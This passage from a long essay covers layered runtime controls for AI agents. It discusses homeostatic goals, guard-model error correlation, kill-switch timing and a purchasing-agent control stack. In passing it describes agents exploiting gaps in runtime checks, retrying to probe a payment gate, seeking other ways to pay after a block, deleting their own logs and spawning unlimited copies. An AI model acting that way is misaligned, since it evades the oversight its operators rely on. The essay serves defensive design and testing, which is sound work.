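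The cut also helps developers, who can attach controls there and change a rule without retraining the model. These controls are easier to inspect or replace than the baroreflex.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a range of designs, from services that only advise people to integrated agents that learn for themselves when to act, stop and recover, but it doesn't recommend making agents more like brains. Integrated agents might cope better with a changing environment, and their control would resemble the body's more closely, but outsiders would have fewer points at which to intervene. The paper expects development to drift toward integrated agents as companies train agents on the results of their actions. It warns that such training can teach an agent to exploit gaps in its runtime checks, and that external controls can't then substitute for a model with sound aims.

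So making the controls more like the body doesn't necessarily make them safer. The purchasing firm benefits from a payment gate that the agent's training has never influenced.

### Goals with set points inside the agent

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has proposed building set points into agents by giving them homeostatic goals. Such an agent would pursue several goals, each with a target, and treat both excess and shortage as errors. Many discussions of AI risk instead imagine an agent that maximises one quantity without limit. Living things mostly behave more like the agent Pihlakas proposes, because they need enough food, warmth and company but can be hurt by too much of any of these.

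A simple version adds up the squared errors:

**total error = (amount 1 − target 1)² + (amount 2 − target 2)² + …**

Because the errors are squared, the agent prefers being slightly off on both goals to being perfect on one and far off on the other. Errors of 3 and 3, for example, give a total of 18, while errors of 0 and 6 give 36. Further effort also brings less benefit as the agent approaches a target. Pihlakas argues that such an agent would rest when its goals were met, would have less reason to take extreme measures, and would be easier to interrupt.

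A target would directly address the problem of a purchasing agent that kept buying chairs because more seemed better. With a target of 40, the forty-first chair is an error. But maintaining a target differs from finishing a task. If the firm later gave away five chairs, an agent holding the number at 40 would order five more, although the manager had asked for a one-time purchase. Pihlakas notes that a request for 100 paperclips likewise doesn't mean that 100 must remain in place forever.

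The sum of squares also allows a large enough shortfall on one goal to outweigh a violation of another. Suppose the agent's goals are to have 40 chairs and to make zero payments to unverified accounts. It has 30 chairs, and only an unverified seller can supply the other ten. Refusing leaves an error of 10² = 100, while making one payment leaves an error of 1² = 1, so the agent pays. Multiplying the payment term by 1,000 would prevent this payment, but not one that secured 32 missing chairs, because 32² is 1,024.

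*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls this kind of failure "boundary trading", in which a system treats an absolute constraint as a weight to balance against others. Pihlakas answers that squaring penalizes large violations heavily, and that designers can treat some safety goals as hard constraints. That seems right, but a hard constraint is a boundary with no set point, so the most important protections would again come from a safe set.

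Another objection is that a moderate agent might build an immoderate one. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips and dislikes effort could copy itself, remove the dislike of effort from the copy, and leave the copy to work tirelessly at making the count a little more certain. Pihlakas replies that the original agent would remain responsible for the copy's effects on all its other goals, and that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but not sufficient. The reply works only if those other goals cover the harm the copy might do.

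The proposal also has the same measurement problem. A goal inside the agent still needs a quantity, and "paid the right supplier" isn't one, whether a developer puts it in the guard or the agent. Present models also don't reliably respect a target when they have one. Pihlakas and two colleagues tested whether the runaway maximising seen in simpler learning systems also occurs in language models, and found that it does in some scenarios.

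## How should fast and slow controls be fitted together and tested?

Agent actions have no set point, but a firm still has to decide how to combine quick, crude checks with slow, careful ones. Control theory can help, because any controller built from limited parts has to trade speed against accuracy.

### Speed against accuracy

A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more detail but more slowly. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, compare two nerves that help steady a person's gaze. The nerve from the balance organs of the inner ear has about 20,000 fibres and lets the eyes compensate for a head movement in roughly 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million thinner fibres, and compensating through vision takes roughly 100 milliseconds. The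 difference is easy to notice, because a hand moving from side to side starts to blur at one or two cycles a second, whereas a still hand seen while the head shakes blurs only above about 20.

In a study of how such layers work together, four people steered a cursor along a winding trail on a screen. In one task, a motor jerked the steering wheel for half a second at a time, like a bump in the road. In another, the trail swung left and right. A third task had both. If a reflex handles the bumps and planning handles the bends, the errors from the first two tasks should roughly add up to the error in the third. Their sum correlated with the third task's error at 0.57 and did not differ significantly from it. In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the wheel's effect, made its steps coarser, or did both. The errors from the two separate changes again roughly added up to the error from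 both together.

The experiments are small, and a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. They also didn't compare people who had two distinct layers with people who had one compromise, so the case for diverse layers comes from the model. In the model, a disturbance of up to one unit per time step causes a worst error of at least:

**worst error = delay + 1 ÷ (2ᴿ − 1)**

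Here R is the number of bits the nerve carries per step, and the delay is the time by which the response lags behind the disturbance. With enough warning, the delay counts as zero. Suppose each extra bit costs ten steps of delay, bumps arrive with no warning, and bends are visible 100 steps ahead. These are the constants in one of Nakahira and colleagues' comparisons, and the formula then gives:

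| Design | Signalling delay | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single compromise | 5 steps for both | 7.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Reflex and planning | 4 steps for bumps, 80 for bends | 7.1 | 0.004 | 7.1 |

The second design cuts the total by about 27 percent. Nearly all of the gain comes from the bends, where the planning layer can send a detailed signal because it has a long warning, which the compromise wastes.

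Unlike a reflex, which must respond to a bump as it happens, an action gate can hold a payment until it has been checked. A slow gate therefore delays the work but doesn't make it less safe. The trade-off applies more directly to monitors that examine an agent while it keeps working. It also applies to cost, since a firm can afford to run a cheap rule on every call but a careful review on only a few. Codex roughly follows this pattern with its sandbox and reviewing agent. Nobody seems to have tested on agents whether two guards of different speeds work better than one medium-speed guard of the same total cost.

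### Why the speeds should differ clearly

An electricity grid has layered controls and a true set point. In Europe the frequency should be 50 cycles a second, and it falls when demand exceeds supply because the generators slow down. The inertia of the heavy spinning machines slows the fall at once. Within about 30 seconds, power plants and batteries raise their output in proportion to the drop. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low, as a proportional thermostat leaves a room slightly cold. Over the next several minutes, a central controller adds up the remaining error and brings the frequency back to 50, which frees the quick reserves for the next fault.

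Running the layers at different speeds keeps them from correcting the same error twice. Suppose a grid loses 1,000 megawatts and two controllers each try to make up the whole shortfall at the same speed. Together they add 2,000 megawatts, leaving a surplus of 1,000. Each then cuts 1,000, and the original shortfall returns. If the second controller makes only a tenth of the correction in the same time, the first round leaves a surplus of 100 megawatts, the next a shortfall of 10, and the swings soon die out. Engineers therefore usually want an inner loop to be several times faster than the loop around it.

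Agent controls can also correct the same error twice, although the megawatt arithmetic doesn't carry over. Suppose the gate blocks a payment because the account number is mistyped and sends the agent the reason. At the same moment, a monitor detects the bad payment and withdraws the payment tool. The agent corrects the number, finds that it can't pay, and starts looking for another way to send the money. If the monitor had waited briefly before acting, the gate's correction could have worked.

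For the purchasing agent, each slower layer should normally wait until the faster one's effect is clear. But if the agent commits a serious breach, such as trying to delete its own log, the firm has no reason to wait before pausing it. Both recommendations are inferred from control practice, not from tests on agents.

### How much harm happens before a stop?

If harm accumulates steadily, a simple product gives its size:

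**harm before a stop = harm rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)**

An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take 900 actions in the two and a half hours that, as Stan reported, OpenAI took to stop its agent in September. It would take three or four in the 35 seconds that Control Room needs, but that time covers only carrying out the stop. If an alert takes 12 minutes and somebody decides to stop the agent three minutes later, the agent will have taken 90 actions before anyone uses the switch. Halving the detection time would save 36 actions, compared with three or four for an instant switch.

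The harm rate also grows with the number of agents. A thousand agents working at this pace take 3,500 actions in 35 seconds.

The formula fails when one action does all the harm, as in the PocketOS deletion. It is also hard to use when nobody knows the harm rate in advance, but a cap in the fast layer can limit that rate and so determine how long the slow layer can take to respond. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay out at most €500 an hour unless a clerk approves more. A clerk checks the payments every four hours and needs up to an hour to decide and stop the agent. The worst loss is €500 × 5, or €2,500. If the firm can tolerate a loss of only €1,000, it has to lower the cap to €200 an hour or shorten the whole response to two hours.

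### What should reviewers see?

In the two-loop model of the circulation, a strong reflex slowed any backup that responded only to the error the reflex left. A strong gate may likewise slow reviewers who see only the harm that gets past it.

Suppose a thief sends the purchasing agent 100 false invoices and the gate blocks 95 of the payments. Reviewers who count only thefts see five, perhaps weeks apart, and may treat them as separate accidents. If they also count the blocks, they see all 100 attempts. That total is the same however well the gate works, although if the gate fails, the firm learns of the attempts by losing money.

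The number of blocks is a noisy signal, however, because most blocks are false alarms when danger is rare. Reviewers would learn more from changes in the count, and from reading a random sample of blocked calls, than from the count itself. If the gate usually blocks four calls a day and one day blocks 40, somebody should find out why, even if no money has gone missing. Reviewers should also investigate a day with no blocks, because the gate may have stopped working. The firm could test the gate every morning by attempting a harmless payment to a deliberately wrong account.

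The argument for showing reviewers the blocks is inferred from the reflex-and-regulator model. The nearest evidence from agents is SafeCoEvo, which retrained its guard partly on the guard's own past verdicts. But no person reviewed those verdicts, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of training on them.

### Retries, queues and tired reviewers

Layers can also make each other worse. A gate that explains its refusals helps an honest agent correct a mistake, but it also helps a persistent agent look for a way through. OpenAI found that its long-running model's persistence created more opportunities for unwanted actions. An agent that retries every 10 seconds can make 360 attempts in an hour, and an imperfect guard could fail to stop any one of them.

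A cool-down period limits this. The software could make the agent wait 10 seconds after the first refusal and double the wait after each further one. In an hour the agent could then make nine attempts instead of 360, while an honest correction after the first refusal would be delayed by only 10 seconds. The wait should apply to every call with the same purpose, such as paying a certain invoice, so that the agent can't reset the wait by changing the amount by one cent. Network software commonly uses doubling waits to protect busy servers, but their effect on an agent that is probing a gate remains to be tested.

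Pauses can also be dangerous. OpenAI's write-up of a service disruption describes how two automatic systems interfered with each other. A protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models, while automated capacity management kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, the system carried out all the queued changes at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service together. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

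In a similar problem that control engineers call windup, a controller keeps accumulating a correction while its actuator can't act, then overshoots when the actuator returns. A clerk could cause something like this by pausing the purchasing agent's payments on Friday. By Monday the agent may have queued 30 payments, including duplicates it submitted when the originals didn't go through. The firm should discard the queue or recheck every payment at the gate against current records, and release only a few at a time. This advice is an inference from an outage that didn't involve an agent's tool calls, though the mechanism is the same.

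Human approval is the other place where one layer can weaken another. If a guard model sends every doubtful case to a person, its own record looks excellent, but the stack still depends on that person's attention. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested several models on 560 dangerous actions. One model let through only 1.4 percent when a request for human review counted as a catch, but 9.8 percent when it counted as a miss.

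The true share of dangerous actions that go ahead depends on the reviewer. In Anthropic's coding study, hired testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers did no better with this model's 47 requests for review, about 8.7 percent of the dangerous actions would go ahead. This estimate combines two unrelated experiments, so it is only an illustration, but it suggests that a firm should test how well its reviewers catch dangerous actions before relying on them. The guard should also send them few enough cases that they can investigate each one.

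### Checks that miss the same things

Two checks that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will together miss 1 percent if their errors are independent. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, they will together miss 5 percent. Each check still misses 10 percent on its own in both cases, so testing them separately can't reveal the difference.

According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), the rate at which both checks miss the same problem can't exceed the error rate of the better check. It also can't fall below the product of the two error rates, unless each check is less likely to miss a problem when the other misses it. For this pair, each with a 10 percent error rate, the range is 1 to 10 percent. Using models from different families makes their errors less correlated but doesn't remove the blind spot they share.

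Yang's measurements on the same 560 dangerous actions come remarkably close to the 5 percent example. The checks were one layer of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. The figures below count a request for review as a catch:

| Pair | Each misses alone | Predicted joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
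| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the rules to a judge helped more than adding a second judge, even though the rules were less accurate. Yang measures each combination by the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. The two judges amount to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with a judge to about 2.1. Pairs of judges from different vendors did little better than pairs from the same vendor.

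Making one layer more accurate doesn't necessarily improve the whole stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting requests for review as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the additional cases.

The result is a good reason to combine a rule with a model, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. Yang detected no link between the errors but had too little data to rule one out. On unfamiliar cases, which involved cloud systems and software infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9 percent of dangerous actions. A check that misses that many adds little, even if its errors are independent. The experiment also didn't include anyone adapting the actions to get past the checks, as an attacker would.

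For payments, the evidence the checks read may matter more than the model that reads it. Three judges that read the same forged invoice can all make the same mistake. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that, at equal safety, a rule requiring approval based on at least two separate sources of evidence blocked fewer correct payments than the best vote-counting rule.

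All these checks also miss things the agent fails to do. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), work on guard models has focused mainly on whether an agent is performing a forbidden action. If the purchasing agent forgets to cancel a duplicate order, there is no call for a gate to block. A slower check with a list of duties and deadlines could catch this, for example by searching daily for duplicate orders that are still open.

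*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an unanswered question whether an agent's protection layers fail independently enough to give real assurance. Yang's data suggest that the answer depends on which two layers are paired, so a firm would have to measure how independently its own layers fail.

### Backup layers and chained guarantees

The chemical industry has long used layers-of-protection analysis for this kind of stack. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event begins, then multiply that frequency by each layer's chance of failing when needed. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, at the University of York, joined the growing discussion of AI guardrails with a white paper that it announced by mid-January 2025. In a layers-of-protection analysis, a guardrail is one layer among several.

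Suppose 50 false invoices reach the purchasing agent each year, the gate misses one in ten, and a clerk misses one in five of those that pass the gate. The firm can expect 50 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one theft a year. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the false invoices. If the clerk instead misses half of the invoices that the gate misses, because both rely on the same supplier record, the estimate rises to 2.5 thefts a year.

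In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose another arrangement, in which each layer checks something different. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone's rest.

1. The user layer compares the plan with the caregiver's request and the home's rules. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water.
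2. The operational layer checks whether present conditions are ones in which the robot may act. It blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
3. The functional layer controls the movement itself. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer guarantees, with a certain probability, something that the next layer assumes. Lower layers also report problems to the layers above them. For example, if someone has rearranged the furniture in a room, the functional layer reports this and the robot gets a new plan.

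The two approaches treat failure in opposite ways. With backup layers, an accident needs every layer to fail. With chained guarantees, the system is safe only if all of them hold. If three layers each fail 5 percent of the time, the chance of an accident is:

| How the failures relate | Backup layers | Chained guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% | 15% |
| They are independent | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
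| They always coincide | 5% | 5% |

Shared failures therefore make backup layers less effective, while in a chain they concentrate the failures in fewer runs. Bensalem and colleagues' most cautious bound, which doesn't assume independence, adds the three success rates and subtracts 2. With each rate at 95 percent, that gives 0.95 × 3 − 2 = 0.85, so at least 85 percent of runs are safe.

Bensalem and colleagues' proposal needs reliable estimates of each layer's success rate, which they acknowledge are hard to get. An agent's steps depend on each other, which breaks the usual statistical assumptions, and the firm would have to measure the rates again whenever it changed the model. The proposal comes from a position paper with illustrative numbers and has not been tested as a system. It also doesn't measure usefulness, so a layer that blocked every action would count as safe.

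Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed, because the information for each check becomes available at a different stage. Their argument is persuasive for a robot but less so for office software, where there is no movement to control once the software has sent a payment.

The most useful part for a firm may be writing down what each layer assumes. When the purchasing agent changed a supplier's bank details and then paid a thief, the gate relied on the supplier record being correct, but no control guaranteed that it was. A designer who had to name that control would probably have noticed that it didn't exist. The firm could then have required a clerk to confirm every change of bank details, and added backup checks in case the clerk made a mistake.

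### A design for the purchasing agent

According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends tightly managed access, human oversight, sandboxing, logging and an emergency shutdown for AI agents, and tells organisations to identify how their agents might fail. A firm still has to decide who may do what, how quickly, and how normal work resumes. For the purchasing agent, the answers might be:

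| Layer | Trigger | Time allowed | Authority | Way back | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and caps | Every call | Under a second, before the call runs | Block or reduce the call | Agent corrects it, with growing waits between attempts | Disconnect the supplier records and confirm that payments stop |
| Guard model | New payee or new recipient | Five seconds, before the call runs | Hold the call for a clerk | Clerk phones the supplier and releases it | Mix a few false invoices with thousands of real ones |
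| Trajectory monitor | Suspicious sequence, or a jump in blocks | Five minutes | Withdraw the payment tool | Clerk restores the tool and rechecks queued payments | Spread a fraud over several harmless-looking steps |
| Clerk | Alert, or daily sample | One hour | Pause the agent and call the bank | Second person approves the restart | Plant false alerts and real frauds, and time the response |
| Stop switch | Clerk's order, or an alert that nobody answers within an hour | One minute | Refuse all calls and cancel credentials | Manager issues new credentials and clears the queue | Stop a working agent every month, including programs it has started |
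| Weekly review | Blocks, thefts and missed duties | One week | Change rules or retrain the guard, but not raise the annual budget | Restore the previous version | Run old and new versions on the same cases |

The payment tool stays off while an alert waits for an answer, so a slow clerk delays invoices but doesn't increase the loss. If the software spreads the cap of €500 an hour evenly over the hour, a theft that the monitor detects within five minutes costs at most about €42. If the agent can spend the whole allowance at once, the loss could be €500. A theft found only through the clerk's daily sample could reach €12,000 in 24 hours under the hourly cap alone, so the firm also needs the weekly cap of €6,000.

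Some of these choices have experimental support:

- Fixed rules stopped forbidden calls in Sankar and colleagues' simulated customer service.
- Rules combined with a judge missed far fewer dangerous actions than two judges did in Yang's recorded cases.
- Updating the safeguards after each task reduced unsafe outcomes in Cheng and colleagues' simulations.
- OpenAI's replays support a monitor that can pause an agent, but the company published no figures for them.

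The time limits, growing waits, restart rules and division of authority are inferences. The expectation that the layers will work well together is also an inference, because none of these studies tested a complete stack, from the first rule to the weekly review.

### Switching off one layer at a time

Physiologists learned what the baroreflex contributes by cutting its nerves and observing what the body could do without it. A firm can test its controls the same way, without harming anyone, in a sandbox with a simulated bank and invented suppliers. It would run a set of ordinary tasks and attempted frauds with every layer on, then repeat the set once for each layer with only that layer off. Each task needs several runs, because an agent may act differently each time.

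For gates, records of past verdicts can provide part of the answer without any new runs. Yang's 560 dangerous actions give these results:

| Stack | Get through with both on | With the first off | With the second off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 7 | 59 | 75 |
| Two judges | 29 | 59 | 59 |

Recorded verdicts don't show how an agent reacts to a block, so the sandbox is needed to check whether it retries in a loop or looks for another way to pay.

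The firm should also switch off layers in pairs. If two checks catch the same frauds, removing either one changes nothing, and a designer might conclude that both are useless. Removing both would show that the firm needs one of them. Testing a real alarm with a broken stop switch would also be useful, because the automatic stop in OpenAI's September incident failed when staff needed it.

Typical results can hide what a layer does. The rats without a baroreflex, for example, had normal average blood pressure. Most purchasing tasks never involve a thief, so the median loss may be zero with or without the gate, even though removing the gate raises the worst loss from €500 to €6,000. The firm should record the median and worst losses, the time to stop, the number of tasks completed and the number of cases sent to a clerk. It should also run the tests at busy times and with some records missing.

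Measuring rare failures takes many runs. If 300 independent runs produce no theft, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without a theft. Deliberate attacks produce failures faster, and the testers should be free to change their approach for each combination of layers, because a real thief would. The failure rate under these attacks can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use.

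Test results also stop applying when the software changes. Yang requested one version of a judge, but the service supplied another in 50 of 112 batches. A different judge missed 17.0 percent of dangerous actions in the new collection, while the version used in the archived collection missed 6.8 percent. A firm that rents its guard model should therefore record which version handled each call and repeat the tests when that version changes.
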